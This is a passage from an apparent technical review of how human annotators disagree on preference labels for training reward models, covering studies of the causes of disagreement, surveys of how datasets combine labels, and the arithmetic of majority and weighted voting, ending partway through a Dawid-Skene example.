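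The nearest recent parallel is *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), which trained models to imitate how individual workers labelled pairs of sentences and explained their choices in two tasks. The models could learn a worker's personal habits from hundreds of examples, but they still had difficulty imitating new workers with only a few examples.

For preference data, Ouyang and colleagues ran a similar test in 2022. They divided their workers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices of workers outside the training data, against 72.4% for workers in it. Guessing would give 50%, so about an eighth of the models' advantage over guessing depended on training with those particular workers' choices. The loss was much smaller than in OpenBookQA. However, all five groups had learned the job from the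 same researchers, so the test couldn't detect a habit that the whole team shared.

### Why practice is hard to isolate

The workers who stay on a project are not a random sample of those who started. Suppose 100 people begin. Half choose the better answer 90% of the time and half 70%, so the average is 80%. Three months later, 45 of the stronger workers and 20 of the weaker ones remain. Their average is now 84%, although nobody has improved. The average can also fall without anyone getting worse, if the best workers leave for better pay. Comparing each worker's late labels with their own early ones avoids mistaking turnover for a change in skill, but the result applies only to people who stayed.

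Guidelines also change for good reasons. IBM researchers used internal workers' questions to identify points of confusion, then clarified them in the training material for the external pool. This probably improved the data, but it means that a worker's first and hundredth conversations followed different instructions.

Agreement among workers can be a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose a team comparing answers to a parent's question about a medicine dose gradually comes to prefer whichever answer tells the parent to see a doctor. Agreement rises, but the workers give less and less weight to whether the dose is right. Agreement also rose among the students who labelled poems for *PO-EMO* after they adopted a common standard, which was what the researchers wanted, so a rise in agreement alone doesn't show whether the labels have improved.

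A developer could separate these effects by starting a group of workers on the same day and giving individual feedback to a random half, while keeping the guidelines and the screen fixed. Everyone would judge hidden items with verified answers in the first week and equally difficult ones in the sixth. The developer would also compare the first-week scores of workers who left with those of workers who stayed. For questions about drug doses, a pharmacist who had no part in the training should set the correct answers, because otherwise workers could raise their scores just by learning the trainers' mistakes.

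## What individual labels reveal about the causes of disagreement

Suppose one worker prefers the long painkiller answer with the excessive dose and another prefers the short, correct one. The first worker may have lacked attention, expertise or familiarity with the task, or both may have read carefully and wanted different things from a chatbot. Researchers need each worker's individual label to find out how common each cause is. Until recently, public preference datasets rarely included these labels, because their creators had collected one label per item or published only a combined one.

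### What workers disagreed about

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues worked with the creators of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to release both datasets' individual labels. MultiPref has four labels per pair of answers, and HelpSteer2 has three to five. The HelpSteer2 labels come from about 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States, who scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between the two. The researchers therefore treated the higher-scoring answer as preferred, counting a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

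Workers diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. A pair counted as diverging if workers preferred different answers and at least one of them saw more than a slight difference.

Occasional carelessness could produce many pairs on which workers disagree. If one answer is plainly better and each of four workers picks the wrong one 10% of the time, they will split on 34% of pairs. But any two of these workers would still agree on 82% of pairs, which gives a kappa of about 0.64, while MultiPref's kappa is only 0.27. Workers making only random errors would have to choose wrongly about 24% of the time to produce a kappa that low, which means guessing on nearly half of all items. The comparison is rough, because MultiPref's kappa also takes account of ties and degrees of preference, but it suggests that carelessness was not the only cause of disagreement.

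To look for causes of disagreement, the researchers read 100 random diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes, grouped into four classes. A pair could have several causes. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to measure how well they agreed, and kappa was just under 0.6.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Answers follow different valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
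| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
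| Errors | False or garbled content in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause in both datasets. When someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other 53. Refusals were a much more common cause in MultiPref, which took some of its prompts from Anthropic's data on harmful requests, so the shares depend on the prompts as well as the workers. The causes overlap, so the shares in each column add up to about 160%, and adding the rows of a class would overstate its total.

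Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not workers' errors. Their coding supports this only in part, because the categories describe how two answers differ, not why a worker chose one. If a worker clicks at random on a pair in which one answer is much longer, any resulting disagreement looks like a difference in taste about length. Zhang and colleagues also coded only the pairs on which workers disagreed. If answers differ in length just as often in the pairs on which workers agreed, length may explain less than the table suggests.

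The "errors" class covers mistakes in the models' answers that some workers missed or minded less than others did, although the paper's abstract calls it "annotation errors". In one example, a user asked for an efficient way to find a certain kind of number in modular arithmetic, and both models named algorithms that do something else. A worker who didn't know the mathematics could judge the answers only by how they sounded. A lack of expertise probably caused some of the disagreement in this class, but the sample excludes pairs in which all the workers overlooked a mistake.

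### Contested choices and reward models

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models can distinguish contested choices from clear ones. They trained some models on the majority label for each pair and others on every individual label, all starting from a small Meta Llama model. They measured each model's confidence on new pairs as the Bradley-Terry probability that the answer it scored higher would be preferred.

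| New pairs, by how workers judged them | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most saw a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Diverging | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences both ways | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

The models were about as confident on diverging pairs as on pairs with a clear winner. This is unsurprising for models trained on majority labels, since a three-to-one vote and a unanimous vote produce the same training example. Training on all the labels made the models less confident on all pairs, including those with a clear winner. It could have helped in theory, because the Bradley-Terry formula fits an evenly split pair best when the two scores are equal.

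A single score also can't show whether workers are indifferent or divided. Two answers should get equal scores if everyone finds them equally good, but also if half the workers strongly prefer a refusal and the other half strongly prefer an answer that complies. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models to predict both the average score for each answer and how widely workers' opinions of it would vary.

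The methods were compared by how often a model ranked a diverging pair as more contested than a pair with high agreement. Guessing would score 50%. On MultiPref, the standard model trained on majority labels scored 46% and the new one 62%, while both predicted individual preferences correctly about 66% of the time. Later work, such as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), also trains models to predict this kind of variation from individual labels.

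AI judges had a similar problem. One judge picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73% of its high-agreement pairs. On HelpSteer2, it picked one somewhat less often for diverging pairs (57%) than for high-agreement pairs (65%).

When workers disagree about which of two responses is better, whether a reward model should be confident depends on why they disagreed. If three workers noticed a wrong dose and the fourth missed it, the model should be confident. Developers can use a model that predicts variation to identify answers workers are likely to disagree about, but such a model learns from workers' mistakes as well as their differences in taste.

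### Asking the same people in two ways

The wording and format of the question can also cause disagreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 graduate students of computer science. Two students judged each of 720 items from Anthropic's data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. In one format, students rated one answer at a time from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers, chose one or neither, and marked whether the chosen answer was a little or much better. The same students judged the same items in both formats, at different times and in a different order.

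Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the preferences. Annotators therefore agreed no more when comparing answers than when rating them one at a time, although researchers often collect preferences because they expect these to be more reliable than ratings.

Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores were at least three points apart. About 10% of ratings and 13% of preferences met this standard, but only roughly a quarter of the items that were ambiguous in one format were also ambiguous in the other (an overlap of 0.25, compared with about 0.11 by chance). They concluded that ambiguity depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

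Two labels are a crude test of ambiguity, however. Suppose 30% of items really divide people, and two students end up three or more points apart on 30% of those items and 3% of the rest. About 11% of all items would count as ambiguous. If two new students judged the same items in the same format, only about a quarter of those counted as ambiguous the first time would be counted as ambiguous again.

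Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same students use both formats, which makes the low overlap more informative. Two people with firm, opposing tastes should disagree in both formats, but most of these pairs did not disagree strongly in both. Individual students were also inconsistent. A student's ratings and direct choice gave the same result 60% of the time, only slightly more often than two students' direct choices did (59%). But a student favoured opposite answers in the two formats only 12% of the time, compared with 19% for two students choosing directly.

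The change of format may not explain all of this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons in the same format after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. That task was different, but some of the students would probably have changed their minds even if the format had stayed the same. To isolate the effect of format, researchers would need some students to repeat the original format while others switched.

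We can't infer from these students how careless or knowledgeable crowdworkers are. They were volunteers from a postgraduate course, had an hour of training and judged only about 40 conversations each, so they had less reason to rush than someone paid by the item and little time to get tired. The researchers also left "quality" undefined to encourage personal interpretations. The study can show that one person may judge the same item differently when the question changes, which is probably true of crowdworkers too.

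Removing the ambiguous items raised kappa to 0.70 for ratings and 0.72 for preferences, which Dsouza and Kovatchev took as a sign that the remaining data were high quality. But removing the largest disagreements raises kappa whether they came from carelessness, unclear questions or taste.

### How to tell the causes apart

In the painkiller example, the only evidence is one label for the long answer and one for the short. Any of the usual causes could explain why a worker chose the long answer, but each would leave a different pattern elsewhere:

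| Cause | Her labels on other items | Asked directly whether the dose is right | The same pair after feedback on the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Scattered errors, including on easy items | Finds the error if she slows down and knows the dose | May choose either answer |
| Missing knowledge | Errors on technical items, often shared by other laypeople | Misses the error | Chooses the long answer again |
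| Unfamiliarity with the task | Errors wherever the same rule applies, fewer with practice | Finds the error | Switches to the short answer |
| Different values | Prefers fuller answers on many subjects, with or without practice | Finds the error | Still thinks the long answer is better, even if she follows the rule |

The item may also cause disagreement. If the parent didn't give the strength of the medicine, two careful pharmacists could assume different strengths and disagree about the dose. Stating the strength should then reduce disagreement among workers, whatever their habits.

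Collecting ten more labels on the same pair would show how many people favour each answer, but not why. A developer would learn more by comparing each worker's labels on related items (some with verified answers), on repeated items, and before and after feedback. Few datasets contain enough of these labels for any one subject. HelpSteer2's workers judged about 75 items each on average, and perhaps one or two of those would concern medicine.

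Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, turn this reasoning into a statistical model. In its simplest form, the model adds up several influences on whether a worker gives the correct label:

tendency to label correctly = baseline + item difficulty + worker's usual tendency + momentary noise

A further term represents stable differences in what workers consider the correct label. To estimate these terms separately, researchers need many workers to label the same items and some to relabel them later. Without repeat labels, they can't distinguish a worker's momentary lapse from her stable view of that item.

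Even good estimates can fail to separate differences in expertise from differences in values. Chew and colleagues warn that specialists may agree with one another and disagree with novices, producing the same statistical pattern as two groups with different values. A worker who never notices wrong doses and one who tolerates them for the sake of a fuller answer can record identical preferences. To tell them apart, someone has to ask them about the dose or read their reasons.

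### Disagreement as information and as error

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that developers should keep disagreement because it records what different people value. If one worker likes a warm answer and another a brief one, neither has made a mistake, and a single combined label presents one preference as if everyone shared it. They believe developers should preserve this variety as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), whether or not it improves the model's performance. They recommend recruiting workers who reflect the population a model will serve, publishing each worker's labels, and collecting ratings and other feedback alongside comparisons.

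Some disagreement also persists among people with similar training. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 AI answers about mental health on eight qualities. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 means complete consistency. Interviews suggested that each psychiatrist was applying a coherent clinical philosophy, so carelessness or lack of training probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement. But a coherent philosophy can still lead to bad advice, and the ratings can't show which of the three approaches would be best for patients.

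Xu and colleagues accept that workers also make errors through sloppiness, misread instructions or faulty software. They cite *Diverging Preferences* as evidence that such errors account for fewer than 25% of disagreements. The figure appears to come from the "errors" class, which made up at most 24% of disagreements, but that class counts flaws in the models' answers. Its share is not an upper limit on workers' mistakes, since careless clicks could also be among the disagreements coded as matters of length or format. Missing knowledge also doesn't fit neatly under either sloppiness or values. The careful layperson who prefers the excessive dose isn't sloppy, but a developer shouldn't preserve her vote as a point of view.

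Asking people to review their own labels is one way to find plain errors. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people (master's students and the first author) label 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. They also explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the four judged whether every explanation made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it.

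In one item, a newspaper insert could cost as little as 5 or 6 cents according to the first sentence and as much as $5 according to the second. One of the four annotators had marked the second sentence as following from the first. On review, all four rejected this label, including the one who had chosen it.

People still supported 89% of their own explanations when they reviewed them. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers kept only the labels that people still supported, and to 0.69 when they instead kept those that most of the other three people accepted. Some disagreement remained after people reviewed their own work, with an average of 1.5 different labels per item.

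The paper reports self-identified errors on 37.6% of items, but this seems to count every item with at least one explanation that its writer no longer supported. Under the paper's stricter definition, a label is an error only if nobody who gave it still supports it. The published counts imply 129 such labels, on at most 26% of items. The researchers drew their items from a set on which earlier workers had disagreed, so neither figure is a typical error rate. The reviewers also saw one another's explanations, so some may have been persuaded by a different reading rather than noticing a mistake of their own.

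Chew and colleagues used the same data to test whether errors came more from the items or the people, and the answer depended on how they defined an error. When they treated the consensus label as correct, variation between items (0.55) was much larger than variation between people (0.09). When they counted a label as wrong if the person who gave it later rejected it, variation between items was close to zero and variation between people was 1.41. They conclude that stable personal differences explain this dataset better than a single shared truth does. But the data came from only four people, so one unusually self-critical reviewer could account for much of the second result.

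In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) treat disagreement as error in tasks such as counting words. In tasks that draw on personal beliefs, such as identifying sexist language, they expect legitimate disagreement but say that some will still come from tiredness or unclear instructions. They recommend practice rounds, short sessions and a small pilot to reduce such errors before interpreting the remaining disagreement.

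They also warn against rules so strict that workers agree on something useless. They recount a study of television violence in which researchers pursued high agreement and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Developers often have to clean their data without knowing why workers disagreed. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) keeps the three labels on each item that agree most closely, and drops the item if even those three are far apart. It says such a gap may arise because the task was too subjective or because workers missed something important. The rule removes the item in either case, so it can discard real differences in taste along with mistakes. If two workers notice an error in an answer and three miss it, the rule may keep the three mistaken labels.

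*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a narrower filter, which treats a label as an error if the preferred answer has a lower quality grade than the rejected one. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study showed a similar mismatch 12% of the time, favouring one answer in their ratings and the other in a direct choice. Some may have made a mistake, but others may have noticed something new when they saw the answers side by side.

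A developer can avoid part of the problem by splitting the question before collecting labels. For the painkiller pair, a pharmacist could check each dose, and other workers could say which answer they find clearer and kinder. The developer would then have any disputed dose checked again, but could leave disagreement about tone in the data.

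## How common majority vote is

Even after splitting the painkiller question into parts, the developer has several workers' answers to each part. If two of three workers find the long answer clearer, the obvious way to choose one label is by majority vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) calls this the most common practice, citing earlier work. Two surveys of dataset creators' methods also found that it was the one reported most often, though many creators didn't say what they did. Neither survey is about preference data, where developers often have only one label per item and so can't take a majority vote.

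### Two counts

In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, most of them from 2018 or later. They found the papers in a copy of Papers With Code, a volunteer-maintained catalogue, dated 26 November 2022, four days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. People helped make the data in 314 of the papers. They wrote or labelled it in 298, and in the other 16 they only checked data that software had produced.

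Klie and colleagues calculated their percentages for majority vote after leaving out datasets that contained only written text or had one label per item, because these don't give a developer several labels to combine. They found majority vote in 68 papers and report this as 34%, which implies a base of about 200 papers rather than all 591 or the 314.

*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) gives a newer count, covering 135 datasets in 36 languages for detecting hate speech and other abuse. Its last searches were in February 2025. Settling disagreements did not apply to 16 of the datasets, which leaves 119.

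| | Text datasets, Klie and colleagues | Hate-speech datasets, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers or datasets with labels to combine | About 200 | 119 |
| Majority vote | 68 (34%) | 48 (40%) |
| Other people decide | 29 (14%), by checking each item | 27 (23%), by adding workers from outside the original group |
| Method unclear or not reported | 92 (46%) | 31 (26%) |
| Majority vote, as a share of those that report a method | About 63% | About 55% |

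The true share of papers using majority vote in the first survey could be anywhere from 34%, if none of the 92 unclear papers used it, to 80%, if all of them did. The same reasoning gives a range of 40% to 66% for the hate-speech datasets. Neither survey proves that most datasets use majority vote, though that may well be true.

Klie and colleagues also defined majority vote broadly. They counted a label as the majority's if at least half of the workers chose it, and they included papers that required all the workers to agree. The 68 therefore includes both developers who keep only unanimous items and those who accept any two-to-one vote, although the two rules produce very different datasets.

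Very few papers took account of differences between workers. Two used the Dawid-Skene model, a statistical model from 1979 that estimates the true labels and each worker's error rates together. A third used a related model called MACE, but only to find spammers during the labelling. One paper reported that a plain majority vote gave better results than a model of this kind. Klie and colleagues found it notable that so few papers used these models, since crowdsourcing researchers have worked on them for many years.

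The survey probably makes practice look better than it was. The catalogue favours popular datasets, and the researchers considered only papers from leading conferences and journals in language processing. Companies often keep their datasets private, so the survey provides little evidence about those. The first author classified all the papers himself, going through them several times over more than 100 hours. Nobody else classified them independently, so there is no measure of how often two readers would have agreed about what a paper did.

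In the hate-speech survey, the categories overlap because many developers used a vote only as a first step. Five papers appear under both majority vote and additional workers, and another five under both majority vote and discarding items on which workers disagreed. For eight datasets, disagreements were settled in a meeting. The two survey teams covered different kinds of dataset and set their own rules for what counted as a clear report, so the smaller share of unreported methods in this survey doesn't show that reporting improved after 2022.

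*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and criticises the habit of treating disagreement as noise to remove with a majority vote or a statistical model. It covers only papers in which labelling was a substantial topic, and more than half came from two conferences on how people use computers. Researchers who write at length about labelling may combine labels differently from those who mention it in a paragraph, so even an exact count from these papers wouldn't show what a typical dataset creator does.

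### Preference and instruction datasets

Coyne identifies how to combine judgments as one of the decisions RLHF developers have to make, and finds that they make such decisions in strikingly different ways, often without giving full reasons. The table below compares prominent datasets rather than a sample, so its row counts don't show how common each approach is.

| Dataset | Judgments per item | What happens to them |
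|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, demonstrations | One writer per prompt | The model learns to imitate the answer |
| InstructGPT, comparisons | One worker for most | Developers split the worker's ranking into pairs |
| Reddit summaries | One worker for most; 10 to 20% of each worker's items come from a shared pool | The worker's choice is the label |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | One, from the worker who held the conversation | The worker's choice is the label |
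| PRISM | One, from the person who asked | The person's scores are the labels |
| Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues | More than one for at least some items | The vendor and then the researchers review batches |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five workers score each answer | Zhang, Wang and colleagues turned the scores into preferences and took the majority |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | At least three | Developers keep the three closest labels, or drop the item if those are far apart |
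| MultiPref | Four | Later users choose a rule; Jha compared five |
| Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues | At least ten for more than 2,582 sets of answers | Researchers can study the choices as a distribution |

In four of these preference datasets, most or all items have only one person's judgment, so the developers had no disagreement to settle on those items. If the only worker who sees the painkiller pair prefers the excessive dose, her choice goes into the training data.

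For PRISM and Anthropic's data, one judgment per item also follows from the design, because the person who types the question decides which reply is better. A second worker could give an opinion, but he would have to guess what the first person wanted to find out. He could still check a fact, such as the name of a president, just as well.

Developers can check labels without voting on them. Dai and colleagues relied on batch reviews, applying their 90% threshold to a sample of at least 10% of each batch. At least two researchers had to approve the rejection of a batch. Workers could also mark a pair of answers as invalid instead of choosing between them.

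This kind of review applies to whole batches. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 labels and the researchers would disagree with 150 of them. If they check 100 at random, the batch has about a one-in-ten chance of reaching the 90% threshold, in which case the mistaken labels outside the sample go into the dataset. If the batch fails, the developer still doesn't know which of the unchecked labels to change. A vote can overrule one worker on one item, but it gives the developer no outside standard for judging the group.

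Review is the usual check on written answers, because a majority vote doesn't work on three different paragraphs. Reviewers can accept, reject or repair an answer, as IBM's internal workers did with conversations that others had written. A developer who reports "three workers per item" for such a dataset may therefore mean one writer and two reviewers. The reviewers see the writer's answer before they decide, so their approval is not equivalent to two more independent answers.

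### Ties and scores

A majority vote doesn't always produce a winner. Four workers can split two against two, which happens in about 15% of random groups of four when 80% of people prefer one answer, and in 37.5% when opinion is evenly divided. An odd number of workers guarantees a majority only if each worker has to choose one of two answers. In MultiPref, workers could also call a tie, so three workers could give three different labels.

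When workers disagree, developers have to choose how to handle the item, and their choice affects the data. Klie and colleagues found that in 8% of cases, papers combined a majority vote with extra workers or experts who broke ties. Wang and colleagues counted nine datasets whose creators discarded items with disagreement. Discarding is cheap, but it removes difficult items and makes people's opinions look more clear-cut than they are. Some creators of hate-speech data instead labelled a post hateful whenever workers were tied, which makes sense if missing an attack is worse than flagging an innocent post. Preference data have no equivalent rule, because neither answer is the safer default.

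Developers who collect scores can average them instead of taking a majority vote. Suppose five workers rate the long and short painkiller answers from 1 to 5. Three miss the wrong dose in the long answer and score it one point higher than the short one. The other two notice the error and score the long answer three points lower. A majority vote picks the long answer by three to two, but averaging puts the short answer ahead by 0.6 points because the two workers who saw the error gave a larger score difference. Keeping only the three labels that agree most closely, as HelpSteer3-Preference does, puts the long answer ahead by a full point.

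Averaging happens to favour the right dose here, but it would favour the wrong one if the two dissenters were mistaken and equally emphatic. It also gives more influence to workers who use the ends of the scale. One worker may score a dangerous error as a 1, while another who is just as worried never goes below 3. Voting removes this difference in scoring style, but it also removes any real difference in how much the workers care.

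### Why developers often buy one label

Klie and colleagues point out that a developer with a fixed budget has to weigh more labels per item against more items. Someone who can pay for 30,000 labels can collect one on each of 30,000 items or three on each of 10,000. If 1% of the prompts are medical, the first plan covers 300 medical prompts and the second 100.

Repeat labels are particularly expensive compared with new items when a model writes the answers. Generating another pair costs very little, but a worker may need several minutes to read and compare two long answers, and the third worker to see a pair needs about as long as the first. Most of the budget therefore goes on workers' time, which the developer has to divide between repeat labels and new pairs.

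When workers rank answers, collecting a second label for each pair means giving up more new pairs. If the budget allows workers to read eight answers to a prompt, two workers could each rank the same four answers, which gives six pairs with two labels each, or one worker could rank all eight, which gives 28 pairs with one label each. Dai and colleagues collected three to six answers per prompt, which gave them 3 to 15 pairs from each. The 28 pairs are far from 28 independent judgments, but a developer who measures progress by the number of pairs will prefer them.

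A developer can make voting cheaper by asking for a third label only when the first two differ. If workers choose between two answers and the first two votes agree, a third can't change the result. InstructGPT's workers agreed about 73% of the time. At that rate, the developer would need an average of 2.27 labels per item instead of 3, so 30,000 labels would cover about 13,200 items instead of 10,000. That is still less than half of the 30,000 items they would cover with one label each, and the developer has to wait for the first two labels before knowing which items need a third.

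Another compromise is to give most items one label and a smaller group several. If 10% of items receive three labels and the rest one, the developer pays for only 20% more labels and can still measure agreement. Stiennon and colleagues used their shared pool of summaries this way. Of the 288 agreement figures in Klie and colleagues' survey, 91 came from part of a dataset, and half of those parts contained 200 items or fewer. With 200 items, an agreement rate of 73% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Klie and colleagues recommend at least 500 items, which would reduce the margin to about four points.

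A shared group of items measures disagreement in the dataset as a whole but doesn't correct the labels on the other items, and it can mislead if the developer picks unusually easy ones. Community Alignment has more overlap. At least 25,820 of its comparisons, or at least 11% of the total, are on sets of answers that ten or more people judged. Zhang, Milli and colleagues needed several choices on the same set because they wanted to learn how preferences vary, though ten choices would be a poor use of money if everyone wanted the same thing.

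Whether to collect one label per item or several depends on how much the developer gains from labeling more items and how often a vote corrects a worker's mistake. Klie and colleagues faced the same choice in their survey. With limited time and money, they had one expert classify 591 papers instead of having several people classify fewer.

### What a published majority hides

If a developer collects three labels for each item but publishes only the majority label, a two-to-one vote looks the same as a unanimous one. Users of the dataset can't tell which items were close, try another rule for ties, or find out whether one worker was always in the minority.

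Klie and colleagues wanted to calculate how uncertain the published agreement figures were, but couldn't easily do so without the individual labels that each team had combined. None of the papers they examined gave a range of uncertainty for its agreement figure. Klie and colleagues recommend that dataset creators publish the individual labels along with the combined ones.

If a dataset is released with vote counts, its users can separate close items from clear ones and replace a simple majority with a stricter rule. To fit a Dawid-Skene model, they also need to know which labels came from the same person, so each label needs a worker identifier. This can be an arbitrary number rather than a name.

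Researchers can now get individual labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues could look for people who contradicted themselves because they could match scores to the person who gave them. Datasets in which only one person labels each item also need annotator identifiers, because without them nobody can see when one person made thousands of the choices.

Combining labels can also discard workers' reasons. In Community Alignment, 44% of the choices come with a written explanation. If a worker on the painkiller item wrote "the dose is too high for a child", a developer could ask a pharmacist to check the dose, even if four other workers had voted for the long answer.

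## What majority vote does when workers are unequal

Suppose four workers prefer the longer answer about a painkiller, and a fifth notices that the dose it gives is unsafe. Whether the four should outvote the one depends on how often each worker is right and whether they tend to make the same mistakes. If an item has a correct answer, such as which of two doses is safe, we can calculate how often a majority vote will be right. On questions of taste, a vote only measures which answer more workers prefer.

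### Equal workers who err independently

Suppose five workers judge which of two doses is right. Each is right 70% of the time, and one worker's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four workers are right. Voting therefore raises accuracy from 70% to 83.7%, and with eleven such workers it would reach 92.2%.

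No other way of combining the five labels would do better here. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) compared majority vote with an ideal rule that uses the workers' true error rates and the true share of items with each label. They proved that when all workers have the same error rate, below 50%, the two rules perform equally well if each label is correct for a share of items larger than that rate. For example, if workers err 30% of the time, each label must be correct for more than 30% of items. Preference pairs usually meet this condition because developers shuffle the order of the answers.

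Majority vote may be the wrong rule when checking for rare problems. Suppose 15% of answers are harmful, workers err 20% of the time, and three of five workers call an answer harmful. The two "harmless" votes cancel two of the "harmful" votes, leaving one. A worker is four times as likely to vote "harmful" when the answer is harmful, but harmless answers are 5.7 times as common. The chance that the answer is harmful is therefore about 41%, and the most accurate rule would require at least four "harmful" votes.

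### A pharmacist and two laypeople

Now suppose a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time votes with two laypeople who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if the pharmacist is right and at least one layperson agrees with her, or if she is wrong and both laypeople are right:

0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.756 + 0.036 = 0.792

The vote is right 79.2% of the time, so the developer would do better to ignore the laypeople and use the pharmacist's label.

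Suppose the pharmacist chooses A and both laypeople choose B. If A is correct, the chance of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If A and B were equally likely to start with, the votes make A four times as likely as B, although B won the vote.

The same reasoning gives the best weight for any worker. A worker who is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favour of her choice by p / (1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote gets the weight

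w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and the answer with the larger total wins. Purificato and colleagues credit the ideal weighted vote to a 1981 paper by Nitzan and Paroush. The pharmacist's weight is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20, and each layperson's is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. The laypeople's combined weight of 0.81 can never exceed hers, so the best rule is to follow her every time, which gives 90% accuracy. It would take six laypeople who all disagreed with her to overrule her. In an unweighted vote without her, about 40 laypeople would be needed to match her accuracy.

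Smaller differences between workers often don't change the result of the vote. If the three workers are right 80%, 70% and 70% of the time, the best rule gives them weights of 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85. Any two outweigh the third, so weighted voting gives the same result as majority vote. Both methods are right 82.6% of the time, which is better than the best worker alone. Under the best rule, a worker with two colleagues at 70% can overrule both only if she is right more than about 84% of the time.

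### When most workers make the same mistake

Voting corrects errors only if most workers are right on the item. A fluent, confident answer that gives the wrong drug dose could mislead most readers. If each of five workers is right only 30% of the time on such an item, the majority is right only 16.3% of the time, and adding more such workers lowers that figure. The workers may also look reliable when they all agree, but all five choose the wrong answer 17% of the time and the right one only 0.2% of the time.

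Most datasets would contain a mixture of ordinary and misleading items. The last column below assumes that workers are right 90% of the time on nine items in ten and 30% of the time on the tenth:

| Workers voting | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 30% of the time | Mixture of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 84.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 21.6% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% | 90.9% |
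| 11 | 92.2% | 7.8% | 90.8% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 90.2% |

In the mixture, a single worker is right 84% of the time on average. If this figure applied to every item, a majority vote of five workers would be right 97% of the time. Instead, it is right 91% of the time, and slightly less often with 25 workers. The extra labels remove the last errors on ordinary items, but they also remove the few correct results on misleading ones, and that loss is slightly larger.

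The 30% figure is invented, but Wen and colleagues measured something close to it. After one kind of training, their evaluators approved 65.1% of a set of wrong answers. If every answer had been equally persuasive, a majority of five such evaluators would have approved about 77% of them.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Log-odds weights require the workers' accuracies, which a developer rarely knows. The Dawid-Skene model, which dataset creators seldom use, estimates these accuracies from the labels. It relies on the tendency of workers who are often right to agree with one another.

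*Fast Dawid-Skene* (Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian, 2018) describes a simple version of the Dawid-Skene method. It starts by provisionally treating the majority label for each item as correct. It then builds an error table for each worker by counting how often they gave each label, and uses the tables to find the most probable label for each item. It recalculates the tables from the new labels and repeats the process until the labels stop changing.

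Suppose a pharmacist and two laypeople judge ten pairs of answers, and the developer doesn't know which of them is the pharmacist:

| Items | Pharmacist | Layperson 1 | Layperson 2 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | A | A | A | A |
| 4 to 6 | A | B | A | A |
| 7 to 9 | B | B | A | B |
| 10 | B | A | A | A |

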